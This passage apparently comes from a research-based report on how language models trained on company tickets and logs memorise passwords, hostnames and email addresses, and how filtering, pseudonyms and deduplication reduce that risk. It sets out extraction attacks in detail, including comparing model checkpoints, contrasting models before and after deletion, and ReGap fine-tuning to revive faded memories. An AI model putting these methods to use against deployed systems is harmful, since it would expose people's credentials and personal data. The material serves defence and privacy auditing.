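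Similar wording is weaker evidence of memorisation than an exact copy. On passages that appeared once in the training data, the largest StarCoder2 model scored 0.475 on a measure of overlap with the original, where an identical text scores 1. It had scored 0.365 before training on those passages, so most of the similarity came from patterns common in Java code.

Part of a secret can be useful too, if the missing part is short. Someone missing only the last four digits of the password in ticket 20417 has 10,000 possibilities to try. A login page that locks the account after five wrong attempts would almost certainly stop them. If they also have a stolen copy of the database's password file, which stores passwords in scrambled form, they can usually check all 10,000 very quickly with a computer. For a random key of letters and digits, four missing characters leave about 15 million possibilities,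 and ten leave more than 800 quadrillion.

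## What changes when the model is retrained on new data again and again?

Most of the experiments so far trained a model once and then attacked it, but a company with a feedback loop keeps producing new versions. It can fine-tune the original model each time on the whole updated collection of records, or it can continue training the current version on only the new records. The first method trains on ticket 20417 again for every new version, whereas the second trains on it once and then on other records.

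### Answers that become training data

Suppose an engineer asks the company's assistant how to connect to the invoicing database, and the assistant replies with the command from ticket 20417, including the password. The software logs the conversation, and the next version of the model is trained on the log. The training data now contains the password twice, once in the ticket and once in the log, so the new model is slightly more likely to reveal it again.

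The speed of this growth depends on how much more often a model reproduces a passage with each extra copy. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that models reproduce a passage more than twice as often when the training data contains twice as many copies of it, and very rarely reproduce one that appears only once.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, users ask 200 relevant questions between model versions, and the company keeps all its records and trains each version on them from scratch. The chance that an answer contains the secret is (copies of the secret in the training data ÷ 100)², so doubling the copies quadruples the chance.

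| Version | Copies in the training data | Chance per answer | New copies logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.3% | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.0% | 8 |
| 5 | 28 | 7.8% | 16 |
| 6 | 44 | 19% | 39 |
| 7 | 83 | 69% | 138 |

With a single copy, as in ticket 20417, the chance per answer is 0.01%, and one extra copy would take about 50 versions on average to appear. By then the company would probably have changed the password.

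But a secret can go from one copy to ten without any memorisation. If a retrieval system puts the ticket in the prompt, the assistant can copy the password into its answer, as agents do with keys they have read. Those answers also go into the log. Copying from the prompt could therefore produce the first extra copies, and memorisation could add more later.

Users may not stop the process either. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a similar loop, without retraining, in assistants that keep a memory of each user. Across four models, the assistant carried personal details forward from its memory, and users confirmed them or did not correct them, so the record became more revealing. The loop also entrenched wrong details. A training loop might likewise entrench a password the model had made up, which would inconvenience engineers but would not help an attacker.

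Nobody seems to have planted a secret in training data and tracked it through repeated retraining. The closest experiment is by Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues (2024), in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*. They gave Pythia-12B, an open model, the openings of 2,220 emails from the Enron collection and had it write the rest. They then fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the results. The original training data for all four models already included Enron emails. To test for leaks, the researchers gave each model five names with their email addresses, followed by a sixth name alone.

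| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 36 | 52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 41 | 53 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 48 | 58 |

Akkus and colleagues think the generated emails helped the models reproduce addresses they had already memorised, because about 2,000 of the emails contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses in the familiar layout. But some of the increase probably comes from better guessing. The researchers counted near matches as correct, such as `jdoe@` for `jdoe13@` at the same company, and reported results for the prompt format and learning rate that produced the most leakage. When they repeated the test on another model, OPT, it also did better with some formats. They treat this as confirmation, though OPT's original training included no emails, so it could not have been recalling addresses from them.

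The generator was also a larger, separate model, so the experiment shows the effect one round of generated text can have, not how memorisation of a secret increases over many rounds.

Random keys may be less likely than other text to get into a model's ordinary answers. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted canaries in film reviews and news articles, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them, and had it generate new ones. They tried to tell from the new text alone whether a canary had been in the training data. A canary had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the generated text as from the model itself. The model memorised unpredictable canaries more strongly than ordinary sentences, but they affected the generated text less, because nothing in a normal request led to them.

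Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unpredictable ending left the clearest traces. The password in ticket 20417 has this form because it ends a routine database command that engineers often ask about.

Studies differ on how much memorised text a model picks up when it learns from another model. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained student models on a teacher model's translations. The students memorised more of the teacher's original training data than models of the same size trained directly on it, by 3.4% for exact matches and 57% on a measure of extraction. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that an ordinarily trained model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. That student appears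 to have learned mainly from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which cover many possible continuations. A company that trains on logged answers uses finished text, as Dankers and Raunak did, so their result is probably more relevant.

### Exposing one person's data by adding or removing another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied how memorisation changes as the dataset changes. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on it for three passes, saving a checkpoint after every tenth of a pass. They prompted the model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text and searched the output for addresses from the training data. An attacker could do the same without knowing anything about the emails.

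Many addresses were missing from the model's output at the first checkpoint after it had seen them, but appeared at a later one. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they found. Late in training, it was about three times as common as immediate memorisation. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B showed similar trends.

Whether these addresses became extractable depended on what the model was trained on after seeing them. The researchers took four of the addresses, returned to the checkpoint where the model had first seen each one, and continued training on different data, seven times per address. The address became extractable in only about 36% of the trials, depending on whether the later data contained similar names. In the researchers' example, training on John McCarthy's address makes Elizabeth McCarthy's extractable. When they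 removed text that shared names with 177 assisted addresses and repeated the training, only 10 were still extractable. The earlier trials suggest that roughly 60 would have been if the overlap had been irrelevant.

Retraining from scratch on a larger dataset had a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the addresses. Of the addresses in all ten training sets, random sampling recovered 5 from the first model and 39 from the last. Adding other people's data had raised the risk to these people almost eightfold. The effect was much weaker when the models always chose the most probable token, with 3 addresses recovered from the first model and 4 from the last.

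Removing data can expose people too. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again without them, and repeated the same prompts. The new model revealed addresses the old one had not. They had to repeat this four times before the prompts produced nothing new. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. Training five more models on the unchanged dataset produced fewer new addresses than the deletions did, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the result. The newly exposed addresses were already among the easiest for the first model to predict, which suggests they were close to being extractable from the start.

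This complicates opt-outs. A customer who withdraws its tickets is protected once the vendor has retrained without them, as Atlassian promises to do, but the model may then start to reveal details of another customer, who made no choice and receives no notice. The finding is a reason to test again after every deletion, on all the data the model has ever trained on. A vendor that tests only the newest records would miss old addresses that the model began to reveal after training on the new ones. The finding is not a good reason to refuse deletion requests, because repeated removal eventually left nothing for these prompts to find.

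Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses. Results for hostnames should be similar, since `db-inv-03` shares most of its name with every other invoicing database. A random password has almost nothing in common with other passwords, so training on similar data should do less to make the model reproduce it.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Each new version also gives an attacker something to compare with the old one. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues measured the difference with a differential score:

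score of a phrase = sum over its tokens of (probability under the new model − probability under the old model)

If an update raises the probability of each of the six tokens in the password of ticket 20417 from 0.001 to 0.9, the password scores 5.4 out of a possible 6. A stack trace that the models before and after the update predict equally well scores zero. A relative version divides each difference by the old probability, which makes small changes easier to see. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the plain score but 9 to the relative one.

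The attacker doesn't need to know any of the text. A search program scores every possible first token, keeps the best, tries every possible next token after each of those, and continues until the phrases are long enough. With two versions of a model, this search recovered a five-word canary that made up one in a million tokens of the training data. An earlier attack on a single, similar model had failed to find one missing word of a more frequent canary, even when given the other four.

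In a more realistic test, researchers trained one model on Reddit comments and a second on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. Given the word "Turkey", a comparison of the two models returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit comments. The same search on the second model alone did not return it among the first 10,000 results.

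The comparison works in the other direction as well. If a company deletes someone's data and retrains, anyone who kept the old model can look for what has disappeared. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this on larger models. They fine-tuned a model on a full dataset, then fine-tuned the original again without a tenth of the data. Their attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and generated the rest by exaggerating the difference between the models:

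log q = log p(after deletion) + w × (log p(before deletion) − log p(after deletion))

Here p is a model's probability for a candidate token, q is the score the attacker uses to choose the next token, and w is greater than 1. Suppose w is 2 and the next character of a deleted password is 4. The old model gives 4 a probability of 0.20 and 7 a probability of 0.25, so the old model alone would produce the wrong digit. The new model lowers the probability of 4 to 0.10 and leaves 7 at 0.25. The formula scores 4 at 0.20² ÷ 0.10 = 0.40 and 7 at 0.25² ÷ 0.25 = 0.25, so the attacker chooses correctly.

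On one dataset of deleted passages, the small model Phi-1.5 completed 10.1% exactly before the deletion and 0.4% after it. An attack that used the old and new versions together completed 22.4%. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 38.4%, 1.3% and 43.8%. Deletion worked very well against someone who had only the new model, but it helped someone who had kept the old one. Using both versions improved results least when the old model had memorised the passages thoroughly, because it could already complete them by itself.

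When a company fine-tunes a public model, the earlier checkpoint is already public. Anyone who can get probabilities from the company's support assistant can compare them with the original model's, and the differences come largely from the company's own records. *Diff Mining* (2026) makes this kind of comparison to help auditors, and finds tokens that indicate what a model was fine-tuned on, even when that material is hidden among ordinary text.

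Very frequent releases, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle, should make it easier in some respects to compare versions of a model. An attacker can collect consecutive versions and link a change in the model to a short period of use. Updates also reveal more when training continues from the current version than when it starts from scratch. In one of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' tests, a canary scored 3.0 out of 5 after retraining from scratch and between 3.3 and 3.6 after continued training.

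However, each short cycle may change the model very little. The attack also needs the model's probabilities, which a code editor does not normally show, so someone who sees only text would have to ask each version the same question many times before the next one replaced it. Cursor trains on rewards for its own model's output, whereas the experiments trained directly on the added text. No study here has tested whether the attack works under these conditions.

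A company can retrain its model often without releasing every version. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained the updated model on a further batch of public text before releasing it, the canary's score fell from 3.3 to 0.3. An attacker who could compare only the first and last versions would have had much weaker evidence of the canary.

### Faded associations that return

The same drop in the score suggests that memorisation of a secret weakens as the model is trained on other data. But later fine-tuning can restore some of the memorised content.

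In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 3,000 pairs of names and Enron email addresses. They then continued training on Wikipedia text until the models gave fewer of the addresses when asked. Their attack, ReGap, starts from a model that has had this further training and uses no real private records. The model generates several possible addresses for each name in a set, and the attacker keeps the 50 answers the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not they are correct. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on those answers with LoRA and asks it for 100 target addresses.

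| Model | Addresses given before ReGap | Addresses given after ReGap (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 40.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 63.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 72.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 21% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 53.3% |

The gains range from 6 to 21 percentage points. To check whether the models had only become better at guessing, Li and colleagues added the same LoRA weights to a copy of GPT-2 Medium that had never been trained on the target addresses. That copy produced 13% of them both before and after, presumably by guessing from the names, while the copy that had been trained on them rose from 42% to 63%. This is good evidence that the recovery depended on the model's earlier training. The attack also worked when the fine-tuning data contained only invented people and no target addresses, although the gain for GPT-2 Medium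 was then about 15 points instead of 21.

The ReGap attack failed on random pairings. In a separate test, the researchers paired names with addresses that began with 12 random characters. GPT-2 Medium initially gave 95% of the target addresses. This fell to 1% after ordinary training on Wikipedia text and was still 1% after ReGap. An earlier version of the attack reached 2%. In the main test, the researchers had derived each name from the address itself, so the model could combine a weak memory with an obvious pattern. The hostname `db-inv-03` also has an obvious pattern, unlike an API key.

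This is only partly reassuring about faded keys, because ReGap is one method and the random test used one small model. The reinforcement-learning experiment described earlier recovered more Enron addresses that could not be guessed from names, but those addresses were not random strings, and nobody has shown the same effect for keys.

ReGap also requires permission to fine-tune the model and read its probabilities, so an ordinary chat user couldn't carry it out. However, a company might cause a milder version by accident if it trains its assistant on the assistant's own logged answers about staff contacts. This is similar to fine-tuning on 50 generated answers chosen at random, which also increased recovery for every model.

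### When forgetting wins

Models can forget sensitive passages that do not reappear later in training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found this in *Hubble*, where they trained models of one and eight billion parameters from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens, with planted passages that appeared up to 256 times. In six of the smaller models, they inserted the passages at different stages of training. They therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training. They also found that memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the dataset. If a company's logs double with every version while the copies of a key grow by a fifth, the key becomes a smaller part of the data, and the growth in the invented example above could slow or stop.

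Other work makes the benefit of early placement less certain. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reviews one study in which models memorised most at the beginning and end of training and least in the middle. Forgetting can also be temporary. Borkar and colleagues extracted a set of addresses after a tenth of the first pass. They could extract none of these halfway through that pass, about a fifth shortly afterwards, and none at the end.

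Training on generated text can cause forgetting. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises earlier findings that when each model in a series learns from the previous one's output, the rarest parts of the original data disappear. A password that appears in a single ticket is about as rare as text can be, so if a company trained only on its assistant's answers, most such passwords would probably disappear within a few model versions, unless the assistant kept copying them from its prompts. In practice, each round of training also includes new logs and tickets, which contain current passwords.

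Which tendency is stronger therefore depends on how the company retrains the model and on the kind of content. The entries below are inferences from these experiments, none of which used production logs.

| Content | Start over on all records | Continue on new records only |
|---|---|---|
| Password in one old ticket | Small risk in every version while the ticket remains | Fades, and probably does not return |
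| Key that agents keep repeating | Copies accumulate, so the risk may grow | Each round teaches it again while it is in use |
| Hostname or email address | Risk grows as similar names arrive | May fade, but similar names can bring it back |
| Record that a customer deletes | The new model never sees it, but an old checkpoint may help expose it | Remains in the weights to some degree, even if nobody can extract it |

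Continuing to train on new records protects old passwords fairly well, but it is a poor way to honour a deletion request. If a vendor deletes a customer's tickets but continues training a model that has already learned from them, it removes nothing directly from the weights and relies on the model to forget. To keep a promise like Atlassian's, the vendor has to return to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on those tickets, which becomes more expensive with every later update.

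## How much sensitive content can filters remove before training?

A company can search its tickets for secrets before training and delete or mask what it finds. Many people who publish datasets evidently don't do this. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, describes Truffle Security's scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face. The scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. They included 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, 8,594 database logins and 223 GitHub tokens that let the holder change the owner's code.

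Truffle Security counted only credentials that the services accepted, so it had little room to exaggerate, though it sells software that finds secrets and benefits from alarming numbers. The count also omits credentials that their owners had already revoked. It's less clear how much damage the working credentials could do. Many of the databases had names that suggest tutorials and hobby projects, and half of the MongoDB databases held less than 2.8 megabytes. The scan also covered public data, not companies' private records.

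At least one key came from a chat transcript, in which someone had pasted code containing an AWS key linked to a Brazilian lending company. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and about 18 copies of it spread from there. A developer who combines several public datasets could therefore train on the same key many times.

### How detectors find secrets

A detector's recall is the share of real secrets that it flags, which determines how many stay in the data. Its precision is the share of flagged strings that are real secrets, which determines how much harmless text the company loses or has to review.

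Ahmed and colleagues compared several types of detector on 8,123 of the suspicious strings described earlier, which they had labelled in GitHub issue reports. Of these 8,123 strings, 888 were secrets.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 761 fixed patterns | 6.8% | 100% |
| Patterns and a randomness test | 11.2% | 97.5% |
| Patterns, randomness test, keywords and other rules | 13.0% | 68.7% |
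| Random forest (a classifier that uses hand-picked features) | 74.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o with examples in the prompt | 70.5% | 92.9% |
| CodeBERT (a small language model) after fine-tuning | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-7B (a larger one) after fine-tuning | 94.8% | 94.1% |

A fixed pattern describes the shape of a string, such as a set prefix followed by a fixed number of characters. Patterns work well for services whose keys have a distinctive format. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) ran Truffle Security's open-source scanner, TruffleHog, on data from about ten million websites and checked with 14 services whether the keys it found worked. For Telegram, whose keys have an unusual structure, 85% of the matches were working keys. The pattern for GitHub matched almost any 40-character hexadecimal code, including session numbers and file fingerprints, and only 119 of its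 1.9 million matches worked. Patterns also miss keys that a program stores in encoded form or assembles from pieces.

The patterns' perfect recall in the table is misleading because Ahmed and colleagues used the same patterns to collect the strings, so a secret that matched none of them could not enter the test. This also inflates the other detectors' recall. They also read 500 randomly chosen reports and found no secret that the patterns had missed. But in a separate test on ordinary repositories, only about 2% of reports contained a secret. At that rate, 500 reports would include about ten with a secret, too few to rule out that the patterns miss one secret in five.

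The password in ticket 20417 has no fixed shape. A pattern can find it after `password=`, but not in a comment that just tells a colleague to try `plover-Tarn-4871`. A randomness test might help, because it looks for strings that are less regular than ordinary words. One common version computes the entropy of the characters:

entropy = −Σ f × log₂ f

Here f is each distinct character's share of the string. The password scores 3.75, while the hostname `db-inv-03.corp.example` scores 4.10 because it contains more distinct characters. Any threshold low enough to catch the password would therefore also flag the hostname and many harmless identifiers.

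Language models do better because they also use the surrounding text, which can show that `your_dummy_key` is only a placeholder. Some cases remain ambiguous. One model classified `AIRFLOW_PASSWORD=airflow` as harmless because the password is just the name of the software, but people do leave such default passwords in place. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better without fine-tuning. However, a company that sends unfiltered tickets to another company's model exposes the secrets it wants to remove. It can avoid this by running the fine-tuned models itself on a single consumer graphics card, which takes about a tenth of a second per string.

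Results on ordinary repositories were worse. In 1,489 reports from 178 repositories, CodeBERT found 26 of 30 secrets (87% recall) and raised 25 false alarms (51% precision). Precision was bound to fall because secrets made up 2% of the cases instead of 11%. But at its earlier false-alarm rate, CodeBERT would have raised about 14 false alarms, so it also performed worse on unfamiliar text. With only 30 secrets in the test, the true recall could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%.

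### Catching secrets before they reach the ticket

*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that uses the CodeBERT detector to warn people while they are still writing a report. This protects the stored tickets as well as the model. The paper compares the extension with two widely used scanners.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| IssueGuard | 92.5% | 92.9% |
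| TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |

IssueGuard's advantage is its precision, which matters a lot for a tool that interrupts people, because they soon learn to ignore warnings that are often false. Precision matters less when a company masks strings before training, since a false alarm then masks only a few harmless characters. TruffleHog looks about as good for masking, and a company could run both tools and mask everything that either one flags.

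Asking people to check their own tickets is not a reliable alternative. Rahman and colleagues had 50 participants submit ten reports each, half with the tool and half without it. Participants were told to look for secrets, but 66% still submitted some when they checked by hand. People trying to fix an outage would probably miss more.

### Why infrastructure details are harder to find

Most infrastructure details have no standard format. Aghili and colleagues collected 41 patterns for sensitive log content from research papers and three large companies, and found none for hostnames. They then built SDLog, a version of CodeBERT that labels each word in a log line. They trained it on 15 of 16 public log datasets at a time and tested it on the remaining one, which gave an overall precision of 94.6% and recall of 91.2%. When they also trained it on 100 labelled lines from the system under test,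 precision rose to 97.4% and recall to 99.5%.

Recall varies widely between types of content, which the averages don't show. This table gives the recall for each type, using the pattern with the best balance of precision and recall.

| Content | Best fixed pattern | SDLog on an unfamiliar system | SDLog after 100 labelled lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses, hostnames and ports | 85.1% for IP addresses, 8.1% for ports, no pattern for hostnames | 97.8% | 99.9% |
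| File paths | 98.1% | 94.8% | 98.3% |
| Usernames | 72.0% | 73.7% | 99.4% |
| Configuration details | 14.2% | 34.2% | 93.7% |
| Web addresses | 99.2% | 0% | 88.4% |
| MAC addresses | 100% | 40.0% | 100% |

SDLog handles hostnames well, at least in logs, where they appear in predictable places. On an unfamiliar system it misses most configuration details, because a number such as 1024 could be a memory limit or a harmless counter. It found no web addresses, probably because its training data contained few. This is a serious gap, since *Proteus* (2026) reports that developers often log complete web addresses containing access tokens. A company would do best to use patterns for content with a strict format and a trained model for the rest.

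Patterns are also easy to get wrong. One published pattern for MAC addresses matched none of them because it required the address to be the only thing on the line. After a small correction, it matched them all. The order of the patterns also matters, because each one replaces the text it matches and can break up text that a later pattern needs. When Aghili and colleagues tried 500 orders, recall for web addresses ranged from 9.4% to 99.2%.

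The improvement after 100 labelled lines may not last. A program produces many lines from the same logging statement, so the test lines often had the same wording as those in the training sample. When developers add new logging statements, recall could fall until someone labels more lines. SDLog also wasn't trained to find API keys and may miss them, so it can't replace a secret scanner.

Details that are harmless alone can also identify people or expose systems when combined. A study cited by Aghili and colleagues found that postcode, date of birth and sex were together enough to identify over 86% of US citizens. If a filter masks the password, hostname and username in ticket 20417, the remaining text still shows that invoicing depends on a database and that many of the company's services may share the same connection code. If another ticket mentions which version of the database invoicing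 uses, an attacker can look up its known weaknesses. A detector that judges one string at a time would not flag any of these details.

### Placeholders and pseudonyms

Once a detector finds a sensitive string, the company can replace it with a placeholder such as `[HOST]`, or with a pseudonym that stays the same wherever the original appears. A placeholder is better for passwords, because the model has nothing useful to learn from them. The choice is harder for hostnames, because if every machine becomes `[HOST]`, the model can't learn that the same machine failed in five tickets.

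*Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts* (Zhang, Paling et al., 2024) describes a compromise that the phone company Dialpad used. The software replaces the names of people and organisations in each call with numbered labels, so "Pam" might become `[PERSON_NAME_1]` throughout. The numbering restarts with each call, which prevents anyone from following a person across calls. A team that included engineers and lawyers examined 200 filtered calls and found leftover personal data in 19, but could not identify anyone. A similar test for secrets would have to be stricter, because a single leftover key can cause harm.

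Consistent pseudonyms are useful only if outsiders can't reverse them. Hashing is a simple way to produce them, by turning each value into a fixed-length code. But there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so an attacker could hash all of them and look up the matches. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation prevents this.

Some methods also preserve the structure of the network. With CryptoPAn, one of the earliest, two IP addresses that begin with the same 16 bits receive pseudonyms that also share their first 16 bits. A model can then learn that faults cluster in one part of the network. But an attacker who can send traffic to the network can create recognisable log entries and work out which pseudonym stands for which address. *Proteus* encrypts the personal data in device logs with a key that changes every day. This should make it harder to follow a device over time, but it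 would also hide a fault that returns to the same machine every week.

A model trained on pseudonyms will memorise the common ones just as it would memorise real hostnames. This does little harm as long as the key stays secret and nobody can infer the real names from context.

### What a filter with 94% recall leaves behind

Suppose a company has two million tickets and 0.4% of them, or 8,000, contain a secret. A filter with 94% recall, close to the best result for issue reports, would catch 7,520 and miss 480. A filter with the 87% recall measured on ordinary repositories would miss about 1,070.

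The 480 tickets could contain 480 different secrets, or 16 secrets that appear in 30 tickets each. The second case is quite possible, because a detector that misses a password in a standard command will probably miss it in every ticket where someone pasted that command.

An attacker is much more likely to recover a secret that appears in thirty tickets than any of thirty secrets that appear in one ticket each. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports that the extraction rate for Gemma-2-2B was 0.8% for secrets with one copy and 94% for those with 20. At those rates, an attacker would have about a 21% chance of recovering at least one of the thirty secrets that appear once, but at least a 94% chance of recovering the one that appears thirty times.

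The difference is also large when an attacker samples text at random. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel) found that models produced a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If this trend continued, a passage with thirty copies would appear 27,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, and 900 times as often as thirty different passages with one copy each combined.

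These figures don't apply to every kind of training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* showed that a model may barely memorise a secret repeated many times in training if it can copy the secret from its input. After filtering, it would still make sense for a company to count how often each remaining unusual string occurs and have someone check the most frequent ones. It could also search the tickets for every password in its password store, which works whatever the password looks like.

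### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated text whether or not it is sensitive, so it can limit the damage from secrets that a detector misses. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents methods for large collections of text, including one that removes the extra copies of any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once.

Kandpal and colleagues tested how well deduplication protects against extraction by comparing two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a large collection of web text and the other on a deduplicated version. They generated a million samples from each model and counted the distinct 400-character passages that matched its training data. The first model produced 1,427,212 and the second 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Deduplication also doesn't seem to reduce models' general quality.

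Training for longer can undo part of the benefit. In the same study, doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled how often a model reproduced training passages, however many copies of a passage the data contained.

Exact matching is also poorly suited to logs. Suppose that during the outage in ticket 20417, the service wrote a line like these every five seconds:

```
06:10:02.114 WARN pool timed out host=db-inv-03.corp.example user=svc_invoice
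06:10:07.391 WARN pool timed out host=db-inv-03.corp.example user=svc_invoice
06:10:12.608 WARN pool timed out host=db-inv-03.corp.example user=svc_invoice
```

An hour of this logging produces 720 lines with the same hostname and username. Software that removes duplicates by comparing whole lines keeps all of them because their timestamps differ. Software that looks for repeated runs of 50 tokens also keeps them, because the identical part of each line is shorter than 50 tokens.

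Near-duplicate matching can help, but it may also fail here. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of three words, then divides the number of runs that two texts share by the total number of different runs in both. Each line above has five runs, and only one includes the time, so two lines share four of six different runs, a similarity of 0.67. Developers often require a similarity of 0.8 or 0.9 to treat texts as duplicates, so they would keep every line. It is better to replace times, request numbers and other changing values with fixed placeholders before comparing the lines, which makes them identical.

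Near-duplicate matching finds many more duplicates in chat transcripts than exact matching does. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested both on 13,197 messages that people had sent to chatbots. Exact matching identified 5.8% as duplicates, and near-duplicate matching identified 31.3%.

The near-duplicates matter because models learn from them almost as well as from exact copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) planted 100-token sequences in books, fine-tuned a model on those books and measured how well a membership test could tell the planted sequences from new ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

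| What the training data contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies with 4 tokens changed in each | 0.87 |
| Ten copies with 32 tokens changed in each | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Four evenly spaced changes were enough to get past the 50-token rule. This experiment measured membership inference, which is easier than extraction. But in the log lines only the time changes, and the text just before the hostname is always the same, so the lines should reinforce each other almost as strongly as exact copies.

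Deduplication software also misses some duplicates because it has to be fast. Carlini and colleagues confirmed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models trained on deduplicated data memorise less, but argued that no method able to process hundreds of gigabytes will find every duplicate. In a feedback loop, the company also has to compare each new batch of logs with everything it has kept. *FOLD* (2026) uses an index to find the most similar existing documents quickly, so the software can check new ones as they arrive.

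None of these methods would remove a password if thirty engineers pasted the same command containing it into thirty otherwise different tickets, because the tickets are not near-duplicates and the command is too short to be detected as repeated text. An alternative is to look for repeated values instead. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) does this for email addresses, either by removing records that contain an address already seen elsewhere or by masking addresses at random, which keeps the records. This could also work well for hostnames, but it adds little for passwords, since a company that can recognise a password should mask every copy. Ordinary deduplication always keeps one copy, and Lee and colleagues warned that it isn't enough for data such as bank passwords.

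### Removing what a model is likely to memorise

A newer approach removes records that a model would probably memorise, whether or not they are sensitive. The privacy scores described earlier were poor at identifying the canaries that an attacker could later extract. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) had more success with ordinary text. They fine-tuned a model once and recorded which passages it memorised, counting a passage as memorised if the model could reproduce its second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They then trained a classifier to predict this from properties of the passage and of the original model, such as the probability the model assigned to the passage and how much one training step on it reduced the loss.

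They used the classifier to rank a million passages from each dataset, removed the riskiest 10% and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the rest.

| Data | Memorised, nothing removed | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |
| Mathematics from the web | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| General web text | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |

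The method works least well on conversations, the type of text most like operational data. The 10% of conversation passages rated riskiest included only 37% of those the model later memorised. A classifier trained on one type of text or one model worked fairly well on others, so a company might not need an extra training run of its own.

This filter would probably remove more stack traces than passwords. The memorised passages tended to be easy for the model to learn and to share a lot of wording with the rest of the data, which is also true of stack traces. A model predicts a random password poorly at first and may improve only slowly, and Borkar and colleagues found such passages the hardest to identify in advance. They also counted only exact 50-token continuations, so a model could reproduce a six-token password without the passage counting as memorised. The filter is therefore better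 used alongside a secret detector than in place of one.

### What filtering costs in usefulness

Removing the riskiest 10% of passages had little effect on the model's performance. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, rose by at most 1.6%, and its accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The evidence on masking is less complete. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on Dialpad's filtered calls and other data. It outperformed GPT-4 and three other commercial models of the time on all four tasks in their test, including writing summaries and classifying the outcome of a call, so filtered records can still be very useful for training. But the researchers did not train a second model on the unfiltered calls, so they could not measure how much masking reduced performance. They also noted that some tasks would benefit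 from the names of people and companies.

Masking passwords should remove almost nothing useful from the training data. Deduplication may remove more useful information from logs than from web text, since the number of times an error occurs helps an engineer judge how serious it is. The company could keep that information by replacing the 720 lines with one line and a count.

Masking infrastructure details probably reduces a model's usefulness the most, although none of these studies measured the effect on a task such as diagnosing faults. An engineer who asks why invoicing is down needs to know which machine to check, and `[HOST]` doesn't identify it. If each machine had a consistent pseudonym, the model could still learn which one tends to fail. The company's software could then translate the pseudonym back into `db-inv-03` for staff who are allowed to see it.

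## What can be achieved by collecting and training on less?

Besides filtering sensitive values out of the records it already has, a company can collect less data, delete records sooner, or train on only part of what it keeps. This is called data minimisation, and it can work even for secrets that no detector would recognise. The effects described below are mostly inferred from the memorisation experiments, which did not test these choices directly.

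### Ways to use less data

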